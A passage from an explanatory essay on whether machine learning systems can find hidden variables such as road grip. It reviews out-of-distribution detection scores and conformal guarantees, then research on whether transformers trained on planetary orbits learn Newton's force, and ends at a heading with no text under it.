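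A second environment can also help. Suppose that in another town wetness has a variance of 3, while brightness still has a variance of 1. Wetness and brightness are still independent, but the mixtures now have a covariance of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. If the learner assumes that the true causes are independent in both towns, it can reject the mixtures. Any other rotation of the two causes also gives correlated variables, unless it only swaps the causes or reverses their signs.

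The difference between towns is used here to split a mixture into its parts, whereas invariant risk minimisation used it to find which features to drop. But the calculation covers only mixtures that add and subtract the causes. A camera combines wetness and brightness in far more complicated ways, and independence alone is not enough to recover them, even when their distributions aren't normal. Proofs that the causes can be recovered in such cases typically need more interventions, more environments or strong assumptions about how the causes produce the picture.

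Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, a review of methods for the physical sciences, that interventions are often unethical or too expensive. Scientists must then rely on observations, simulations and what they already know about the field. Car makers can intervene more easily than most, since they can wet a test track.

### Grouping unfamiliar objects

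So far the missing item has been a quantity, but it can also be a kind of object. Suppose a company has labelled pictures of cars, lorries and bicycles, and many unlabelled pictures from a city where people also ride electric scooters and cargo bikes. Generalised category discovery is the task of sorting all the unlabelled pictures, putting familiar objects into their known classes and forming new groups for the rest.

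A typical method starts with a network that has already learned features from a broad collection of pictures. Further training makes the features of two altered copies of the same picture more similar, and does the same for labelled pictures from the same class. The software then clusters all the pictures by their features, keeping the labelled ones in their known classes. Many versions must also estimate how many new classes there are.

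The new groups have no names, so researchers score them by pairing groups with true classes in whichever way gives the most correct answers. Suppose the pile has 60 pictures of known objects, 20 of scooters and 20 of cargo bikes. The software sorts 54 of the known objects correctly, puts 15 of the scooters in one new group, and puts 12 of the cargo bikes in another. Its accuracy is 90% on old classes and 67.5% (27/40) on new ones. Reporting the two figures separately matters because the overall accuracy of 81% doesn't show that the method did worse on the new classes, which it was built to find.

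A group of similar pictures can prompt a person to add the label "electric scooter", but it contains no information about how the object behaves, such as how quickly a scooter turns. The clustering also depends on existing features, so it can't separate black ice from wet asphalt if those features don't distinguish them. A single scooter doesn't form a cluster, so the method is likely to group the first one a car encounters with bicycles.

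### Introducing a concept through experiments

AI-Newton, a system that physicists at Peking University presented in 2025, comes closer to inventing a quantity the way a scientist does. It takes data from many simulated mechanics experiments and proposes new concepts and laws that use them. For example, when different balls hang from the same spring, each ball stretches it by a characteristic amount. The system can record that amount as a property of the ball and then use it in other experiments, where it serves as mass. In this way it recovered Newton's second law and the law of gravitation, among others.

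To pass the test here, a new concept must remain useful outside the experiment that suggested it. Neural state variables were never tested this way, because each set described a single system. For the car on ice, a variable that explained both long stops and skids on bends would be much better evidence of grip than one that explained only the stops. But AI-Newton also depended on what people supplied. They chose experiments with balls of different masses, and if every ball had weighed the same, AI-Newton would have had no difference to record. Because it was rediscovering known physics, its designers could choose experiments they knew would be informative.

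### Discovery after the fact and discovery on the road

All of these methods work on data that somebody has already collected. The count of the double pendulum's variables took what Columbia Engineering describes as "a few hours" of analysis, in addition to the time spent filming. The training and validation videos showed about 15 minutes of swinging in total. The cubed-error method needs many stops and a second source of measurements, and category discovery needs many pictures. This is no drawback for research, since most biologists would accept a month's wait for a program to find a useful new variable.

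A car braking from 20 m/s on ice slides for about 20 seconds, and it reaches a lorry 29 m ahead in about a second and a half. None of these results shows a deployed model forming a new variable in that time. Once trained, the network for the double pendulum can probably convert new frames into its four variables quickly, but the number of variables is fixed. If someone attached a third rod, the pendulum would have six variables and the network would still produce four. The researchers would have to film the new pendulum, estimate the dimension again and retrain the network.

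The language models that worked out unfamiliar rules in the ARC-AGI-3 games come closer, because they did so during play, without retraining. However, the games advanced only when the models made a move.

Faster computers would remove only part of the difficulty. Suppose that during a single slide, a car measures its deceleration as 1 m/s² instead of 7. Either ice or failed brakes would explain this. To tell them apart, the car needs another measurement, such as the speed of its wheels, which tend to lock on ice and keep turning if the brakes have failed. A car with a wheel sensor and suitable software can distinguish the two in a fraction of a second, but only because engineers chose the variable years before.

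A fleet is better placed than a single car to find a missing variable. If the first few cars to drive on ice send back their records, the company can search them for the variable overnight, and perhaps install a grip sensor by the following winter. The other cars can then use a variable that their models lacked when they left the factory. The first car can't wait for the new model, so it has to slow down when warned that conditions are unfamiliar.

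## The view that a system need only notice unfamiliar input

At 7.5 m/s, a car can stop within 29 m even on ice. If it slows to that speed whenever the road looks unfamiliar, it can avoid a lorry 29 m ahead without a variable for grip. The same low speed helps if the brakes are worn, or if the object ahead is of a kind the car has never encountered. Advocates of out-of-distribution detection rely on the fact that one cautious action can cover many surprises, so the system doesn't have to tell them apart. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) mentions two such actions, asking a person to look at the unusual case and continuing under a more conservative policy.

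Caution also makes sense because a collision does far more harm than a needless slowdown. If it is 10,000 times as harmful, slowing down is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a collision. A detector can therefore be useful even if most of its alarms are false. But the plan requires a fallback that is safe in conditions nobody foresaw. A hospital program can pass a strange scan to a radiologist, but a car that stops in a tunnel may create a new danger. The alarm also has to come early. Slowing from 20 m/s to 7.5 m/s takes 25 m on a dry road but 175 m on ice, so the car has to react to the frost's appearance well before its wheels reach it.

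Engineers have long used monitors that check rules written by experts, such as a speed limit. Nobody can write such a rule for the pixels that make up a runway, so developers turned to monitors that learn what normal data look like. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several runtime monitors, which check during operation whether to trust a model's output. One checks whether conditions such as the weather lie within the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system was designed for. Another compares the input with the training data. A third looks for signs that the model itself is failing, such as an object that vanishes between one video frame and the next. Most research on out-of-distribution detection concerns the comparison with training data.

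### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input x a strangeness score, s(x), and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold λ. To set λ, developers might score 1,000 familiar pictures that they kept out of training, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and put λ between the 950th and the 951st. The detector then accepts about 95% of familiar pictures. Setting λ this way requires no unfamiliar examples, which is one reason advocates hope detectors will catch inputs nobody thought to collect.

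Testing the detector requires unfamiliar inputs. FPR95 is the share of them that the detector wrongly accepts when λ is set so that it accepts 95% of familiar ones. If 30 out of 200 unfamiliar pictures score below λ, FPR95 is 15%. Hendrycks and colleagues instead define FPR95 as the share of familiar inputs that cause false alarms when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

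AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose four familiar pictures score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three unfamiliar ones score 4, 5 and 7. The unfamiliar picture has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar and FPR95 is 15%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the detector catches 85 of the 100 but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 60 is real. On a camera that takes ten pictures a second, the same threshold would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. Accepting 99.99% of familiar pictures would cut this to one about every 17 minutes, but more unfamiliar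 pictures would get through.

### Scores from the model's answers

A classifier's last layer produces one number z for each class, and the softmax formula, which CLIP also applies to its caption scores, turns these outputs into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest detector treats an input as unfamiliar if the highest probability the network assigns to any class is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this works better than one might expect. They gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%, even though noise contains no digit. This is partly because the exponential function turns a small lead in the outputs into near-certainty. But the network usually assigned even higher probabilities to the digits it classified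 correctly, so the detector still reached an AUROC of 0.90.

The softmax formula discards information that a detector could use. Suppose a network with three classes gives one picture the outputs (6, 1, 0) and another the outputs (3, −2, −3). The network responds much more strongly to the first picture, but both get a top probability of 0.991. This is because each output for the second picture is 3 lower, which multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor.

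Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this difference:

E(x) = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the first picture, the exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 407.1, so the energy is −6.0. For the second, they add up to 20.3, so the energy is −3.0. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so a threshold at −4.5 would accept the first picture and flag the second. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest output. This is −6.009 + 6 for the first picture and −3.009 + 3 for the second. Both equal −0.009, so the top probability is the same for both pictures, because the difference in energy cancels the difference in largest output.

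Liu and colleagues found much the same with two real pictures. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network's top probability was 1.0 for one of these photographs and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the two pictures' energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that familiar inputs have low energy because training raises the output for the correct class. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the usual loss depends only on the differences between outputs. The loss is the same for (6, 1, 0) and (3, −2, −3), so a strong response to familiar pictures is a side effect of training. The paper also proposes further training to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar pictures directly, by penalising familiar pictures whose energy is above one limit and sample outliers whose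 energy is below another.

### Scores from the model's features

The last layer keeps only what helps to tell the known classes apart. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore looked one step earlier, at the features h = Φ(x). They averaged the training features for each class k to get a centre μₖ, and measured how the features spread around these centres with a matrix C, which all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

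s(x) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives more weight to departures in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose that, within each class, one feature has a variance of 4 and another has a variance of 0.25. A picture 3 units from the nearest centre along the first feature scores 3²/4 = 2.25. A picture only 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16 and is much more suspicious.

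The method also lets people act on an alarm without retraining the network. Once they have labelled some of the flagged pictures as cargo bikes, the software can average those pictures' features and add the result as a new centre.

The formula assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on a trained network and found that it failed. Mahalanobis++, a later version described in *MahaVar* (2026), first scales each feature vector to length 1, which tends to bring the clouds closer to the assumed shape.

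Sun's team dropped the assumption. They also scaled the features to length 1, but measured the distance from the new input to its kth nearest neighbour among the training examples. Suppose the features of buses form a crescent. Their average may lie in the empty space between the horns, so an object there would have a Mahalanobis distance close to zero although no bus resembles it, but its 50th nearest neighbour would be far away. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first also prevents a single odd training picture from making a strange input seem normal. However, the system has to store the training features and search them for each new input, though Sun and colleagues say that modern software can do the search in milliseconds.

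Answers and features can each miss things that the other shows, so some detectors combine them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, give the example of a model that confidently labels a picture of a crab as "clapping", although it never saw a crab in training. Their method relies on familiar features lying mostly within a small number of directions. It splits the features of a new input into a part that fits those directions and a remainder r, the residual, which does not. It then treats the length of the residual as evidence for an extra class, "none of the above", with the output

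z₀ = α‖r‖

The constant α puts z₀ on the same scale as the other outputs. It equals the average top output on training pictures divided by their average residual. The ViM score is the softmax probability of the extra class, and it ranks inputs in the same order as the scaled residual plus the energy, α‖r‖ + E(x).

| Outputs | Residual | Top probability | Energy | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
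| (6, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.991 | −6.0 | 0.50 |
| (3, −2, −3) | 2 | 0.991 | −3.0 | 0.95 |
| (6, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.991 | −6.0 | 0.95 |

The energy score can't separate the first picture from the third because their outputs are identical. ViM flags the third picture for its unusual features and the second for its weak outputs. A ViM score of 0.50 is ordinary here, because a picture with an average residual and an average top output gets that score. As before, developers set the threshold on familiar data.

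### The Vendi novelty score

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start instead from the diversity of a collection. A Vendi score estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. The version they use for each class compares each picture with every picture in the class, including itself, by taking the cosine of the angle between their features. The score is the reciprocal of the average squared cosine. Nine pictures with identical features have an average of 1, so they count as one item. Two pictures with features at right angles have an average of ½, so they count as two.

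The novelty of an input x for class c is the amount by which it would increase the diversity V of that class:

Δ_c(x) = ln V(class c with x) − ln V(class c)

Adding a tenth identical picture to the nine leaves V at 1, so its novelty is zero. If the tenth picture's features are at right angles to the others, the average squared cosine falls to 82/100, V rises to 1.22, and the novelty is 0.20. Adding one picture changes V less in a large class than in a small one, so the full score multiplies each Δ_c by the number of training pictures in the class. It also gives more weight to classes to which the model assigns higher probability, and can subtract a similar measure for the whole training set.

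Softmax and energy scores measure the model's response to an input, and distance scores measure how far the input lies from a class centre or a neighbouring training example. The Vendi novelty score measures how much variety the input would add to a class. An unusual image adds less to a class that is already varied, so the score accounts for differences in variety between classes, whereas the standard Mahalanobis distance uses the same spread for all of them. The Vendi score also doesn't assume that classes are normally distributed or require a search through the training examples.

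In practice, the method differs less from a distance score than this suggests. To save time, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the main direction of each class's features. Δ_c then depends on the input only through the angle between its features and that direction, and a wider angle gives a higher score. With ResNet-50, the method took 0.78 milliseconds per picture, including running the network, compared with 64.66 for a refined Mahalanobis method, its closest competitor in accuracy on ImageNet. It also worked about as well with 1% of the training pictures as with all of them. Its adjustable settings are a weaker point, because the researchers chose them using pictures of random noise, which may not resemble what a camera records on the road.

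### Training with sample outliers

All the scores so far can work with a model whose training is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues instead changed the training itself, in a method called outlier exposure. The network continues to learn its normal task, but it also receives pictures x′ that belong to none of its classes, and training pushes it to give every class the same probability for them. For a classifier, it minimises

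average loss on familiar pictures + λ × average H(U; f(x′))

where U assigns equal probabilities to all classes, H measures how far the model's probabilities f(x′) are from that, and λ is now a weight rather than a threshold. With three classes, equal probabilities give H = 1.10, the lowest possible value. The outputs (6, 1, 0) give 3.68, so training has a strong reason to make the network less confident about such a picture.

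Nobody can supply examples of every kind of unfamiliar input, so the method is useful only if the network's caution extends to kinds it was not trained on. In some cases it did. For example, a network for reading house numbers became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs after it was trained with ordinary photographs as outliers. But when the outliers were pictures distorted with noise, the network memorised the look of the noise and detected other unusual pictures no better than before. The textbook-style survey *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that such methods depend on whether the chosen outliers realistically represent the ones that later arrive. For example, outliers chosen by a developer who expects electric scooters may not help the system detect ice.

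### Modelling the inputs themselves

A more direct approach is to estimate how common each kind of input is. A density model learns a function p(x) that is high where training data are plentiful, and the system declines to answer when p(x) is low. The idea dates from the 1990s or earlier, but it can fail. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that density models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

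A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is atypical, since nearly all real ones contain about 600 heads, but a detector that flags only improbable sequences would accept it. Nalisnick and colleagues traced their result to something similar. House-number pictures vary less than CIFAR-10's photographs, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution, where the density is high.

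Density also depends on how one describes the data. If the firm's speeds are spread evenly between 5 and 30 m/s, stops from 5 m/s and 30 m/s have the same density. If the firm describes the same dry stops by stopping distance, the density at the shortest stop is six times that at the longest, because distance grows with the square of speed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) suggests that the failures come from measuring density in pixels, and argues that density models can compete with other detectors if they work on features instead. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) also uses features, taken from a network already trained on other pictures.

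Reconstruction methods avoid calculating a density. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from familiar pictures. The detector adds noise to a new picture, lets the model restore it, and measures the distance between the original x and the restored version x̂:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖

A model that has only restored cars may turn a noisy cargo bike into something more like a car, so the distance between the original and the restored version is large. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses this score to detect unfamiliar states and actions in a system that learns from recorded behaviour, and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. However, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that a model may restore unfamiliar inputs just as well as familiar ones, or better. A blank wall, for instance, has little detail to get wrong. *DUO* therefore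 adds a second signal that measures how sensitive the model's internal features are during restoration.

### Conformal methods and their guarantee

Conformal methods turn any of these scores into an alarm with a guaranteed rate of false alarms. Developers score n familiar inputs that played no part in training, known as the calibration set. For a new input x they calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

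and raise an alarm if p is 0.05 or less. With 999 calibration pictures, this happens when the new picture is among the 50 strangest of the 1,000. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The argument works for any score and any distribution of the data, and it holds exactly even for small samples. With 19 calibration pictures, the alarm goes off only if the new picture is stranger than all of them, which has a chance of 1 in 20.

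The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. A detector that gave every picture a random score would also satisfy the guarantee, but would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

A related method puts a range around a prediction. Suppose the firm calibrates its dry-road model on 999 stops and finds that the 950th smallest error is 1.5 m. It can then predict that a car at 20 m/s will stop in 29 m, give or take 1.5 m, and the range will contain the true distance at least 95% of the time. That rate is an average over all stops, so if 4% of the calibration stops and of later stops were on ice, the range could be wrong for every icy stop and the guarantee would still hold.

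Both guarantees assume that the calibration data and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A shift breaks this assumption. If the firm calibrated in July and the first frost comes in November, the November stops were not equally likely to appear anywhere in the list. The range of 27.5 m to 30.5 m is far too low for every icy stop from 20 m/s.

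Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. The correction is exact for a covariate shift if they know how much more common each input has become. It can't help with frost if the calibration set contains no icy stops to give more weight to.

A broken assumption can be useful for an alarm, because a very low p is evidence that the new input doesn't come from the old source, which is what the detector is meant to find. But this evidence can mislead in both directions. A new camera may raise the scores of ordinary pictures and cause constant alarms. And if the detector receives only the speed, as the firm's model does, it raises no alarm on ice. Advocates would give the detector a camera, but it would still have to find the frost in the picture.

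## Does accurate prediction produce the underlying variable?

A detector can find frost in a picture only if it has a feature that responds to frost. People who expect a lot from broad training think that ordinary training will usually supply one, because a model eventually has to compute the underlying quantities to predict many different things accurately. Sceptics expect a model to learn whatever predicts well on its training data, even if that isn't the underlying quantity, like the network that told stars from moons by their position. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models have mastered finding patterns and are quickly getting better at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for proposing new explanations. His example is general relativity, which Einstein developed from few observations.

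Planetary orbits make a clean test of this disagreement. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let astronomers predict the planets' positions very accurately, but it didn't explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same force explains tides and falling apples, which ellipses don't. In a simulation, researchers know the exact force at every point of an orbit, so they can check whether a model that predicts positions has also found the force.

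This problem is easier than the dry-road firm's because gravity changes along an elliptical orbit and bends the planet's path at every step, so its effects appear throughout the training data.

### Accurate positions and wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded 1,000 positions from each. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Transformers normally read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun, into 7,000 bins. With two coordinates per position, the data came to 20 billion tokens.

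The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not trained on, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the quantities it was predicting. Its squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a rule that assumes planets stand still.

The researchers then trained the network a little further on forces. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the force at 1% of the points on each orbit, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used 10,000 simulated systems and only the size of the force. To find out what rule the predictions followed, they ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the predictions.

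| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The researchers also ran the search on predictions from a simple method, which they call an oracle, that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so it works when the predictions follow the law.

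Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but they may be reading too much into the formulas. All five samples came from one network's predictions for the same 1,000 test systems, so if the network had followed one simple but wrong law, the search should have found much the same formula each time. More likely, the predictions followed no short formula, and the search found a different poorly fitting one for each sample. Under either explanation, the network was not using Newton's law.

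The positions reveal almost nothing about a planet's mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path round a much heavier star. The size of the force depends on that mass, so the test could be considered unfair. But in the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the lighter body visibly moves more than the heavier one. For that network, the search gave m₁/exp(r), which is simpler but still wrong.

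### The inductive bias probe

A network might have found a good description of the planets that doesn't use force, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner does well in some worlds because of its inductive bias. This bias is easiest to see when the learner has to fill large gaps from a few examples. The probe tests whether a network fills those gaps according to the state, meaning the facts about a situation that determine what can happen next.

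The simplest case is a counter on a row of five squares. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take the counter from square 1 to square 2. The researchers first train a network to predict moves. They then give every square a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on 100 sequences labelled by their final square, and have it label other sequences. If the network has a variable for the counter's square, it should give both example sequences the same label, even if only one of them was in the labelled training data.

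Repeating this with 100 random labellings gives two scores. The first rises when the network gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and the second rises when it gives different labels to sequences that end in different states. Both are needed because a network that gives every sequence the label 0 does perfectly on the first and fails the second. On each score, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

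The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its predicted moves were always legal. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The orbit version of the probe used numbers instead of labels. The orbit network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

They also tested networks on Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares. The networks learned from lists of the moves in 20 million games, and their top prediction was nearly always a legal move. On the probe, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer of the same design that had never trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure, learning to predict moves had not helped the transformer capture the state of the board.

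A further experiment suggests why. The researchers took networks that could already predict moves and trained them to output the whole board. The boards often had errors, but even then the legal moves were frequently exactly the same as on the true board. The networks had kept only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. CLIP's trouble with the distance of cars probably had a similar cause.

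The paper also contains evidence that learning to predict moves does produce features that carry a good deal of information about the board, even if the probe's 100 examples weren't enough to bring it out. After being trained to tell which colour had more discs on the board, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that earlier training.

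### Language models that have read Newton

Newton's law appears many times in language models' training data, so the difficulty for them is using it. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the force on the planet at ten of them. The models had to predict the force at the other 440, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces.

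In the printed example, the first known number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, at the position (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun there is 728.3, and multiplying it by the known number gives 0.0212. Under an inverse-square law, this product is the same everywhere on the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing number should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

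Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a model trained on text that states a law can still fail to apply it when nobody names the quantity involved. The driving model would make the same kind of mistake if it correctly wrote "the road looks icy" and then braked too late.

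### A network with a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave the most direct reply in *From Kepler to Newton*. They blamed the design of the orbit network, beginning with its use of tokens. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data which bins are next to each other.

Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to test how well the network had learned the coordinates. A linear probe takes h, the list of numbers inside a network for some input, and looks for fixed weights t that bring t·h as close as possible to a known quantity, such as the x coordinate. A high R² means that the quantity is easy to read off. For the numbers representing tokens in the network that Vafa and colleagues had published, R² was about 0.86 for each coordinate. When Liu and colleagues plotted the probe's coordinates for points on a circle, they got four fuzzy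 clouds. A network needs accurate distances to compute an inverse-square force.

In small experiments with sine waves, the share of the variation that the probe missed was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. If a developer doubles the number of bins, the network therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

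This can't be the whole explanation, because the original network predicted positions almost perfectly. It must have represented them accurately somewhere, perhaps in a form that a linear probe doesn't detect. Liu and colleagues allow for that possibility.

The researchers then replaced the tokens with coordinates written as plain numbers. When the network predicted 50 steps in a row from its own outputs, small errors now grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With well-chosen settings, these networks predicted better than the token-based ones at every amount of data tested. But the force was still blurred, and it became sharp only when the researchers shortened the context, the number of past positions that the network receives.

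Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the time step Δt is short:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + aΔt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the shift due to gravity. The acceleration a is the force divided by the planet's mass. It points towards the sun and has size GM/r², where M is the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 and Δt to 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). In a straight line it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), the next point on the circle. To predict accurately from only two positions, a network has to work out this shift, which means computing something equivalent to the force.

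A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The linear probes suggest that this happened.

| Quantity | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The probe missed about 10% of the variation in the force with 100 positions and 0.1% with two. Contexts of intermediate length gave results in between.

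### Accuracy favoured the ellipse

The network with the long context made better predictions because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than an estimate of the planet's speed from two positions. A developer who compared the two networks on held-out orbits would therefore have chosen the one that learned the ellipse over the one that learned the force.

Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which was one of the few observations supporting Einstein's general relativity. If astronomers had sorted Mercury's positions into the 7,000 bins that Vafa and colleagues used, this extra drift would have taken more than 10,000 years to move the planet by one bin. Accounting for it would have barely lowered the average error that a network is trained to minimise.

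Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that position and velocity determine a planet's next move, which is part of Newton's physics, although they describe the preference for recent positions as a minimal assumption. The probe also depended on prior knowledge, because fitting the weights t required a list of the true forces, and somebody who had never heard of force could not have written one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing "requires us to know what to look for". Chen and colleagues had the opposite difficulty with the double pendulum, since their program produced four variables that nobody could fully interpret.

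A successful linear probe also does not show whether the network uses the quantity. Vafa and colleagues note that when several descriptions can be read from a network, a standard probe can't show which one the network relies on. The arithmetic gives good reason to think the two-position network uses the force to predict positions. Whether it would use the force for anything else is unknown, because Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on it.

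Their simulation was also simpler than the original. All of their planets orbited the same star, with GM = 1, whereas the stars in the original data ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. For a star twice as heavy, the shift in the example should be 0.08, but the two-position network would still compute 0.04, because the star's mass, like grip in the dry-road model, never varied in training. Varying the mass would not be enough to fix this, because two positions of one planet don't reveal how strongly its star pulls. The network would need at least three positions, so the remedy can't be applied unchanged to the original problem.

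Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes the force would cope with situations far outside its training, and that one that fits an ellipse would not. A spacecraft that briefly fires its engine shows why this is plausible. Soon after the burn, two new positions are enough to calculate its path from the force, but most of the last 100 positions still belong to the ellipse it has left. Liu and colleagues did not test such a case.

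### Language models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Large language models are harder to test for discovery because their training text already covers most of what people have discovered. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. A fair version needs a model whose training text doesn't mention those breakthroughs, and several groups now train models only on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library.

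Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old texts is difficult. Luo and colleagues report that talkie could name the American president of 1936, and that TypewriterLM produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced TypewriterLM's two errors to publications that the library had catalogued under their first year, before 1913, although they continued for decades. Such leaks are rare, and TypewriterLM showed knowledge of at most 0.6% of the 1,168 events from after 1913 on which it was tested. But a single misdated volume of a physics journal could spoil a test on relativity.

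The models are also weak, so a failure to rediscover relativity would prove little. On difficult school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. Part of the gap may come from the questions' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

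One developer has already tried something close to the Einstein test with GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model trained on texts from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained further, by trial and reward, on experimental results that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal). That version scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. This isn't an independent rediscovery, because someone who already knew the later physics chose the contradictions to train on. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models, so it may have picked up some modern physics from them.

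### An experiment that could settle it

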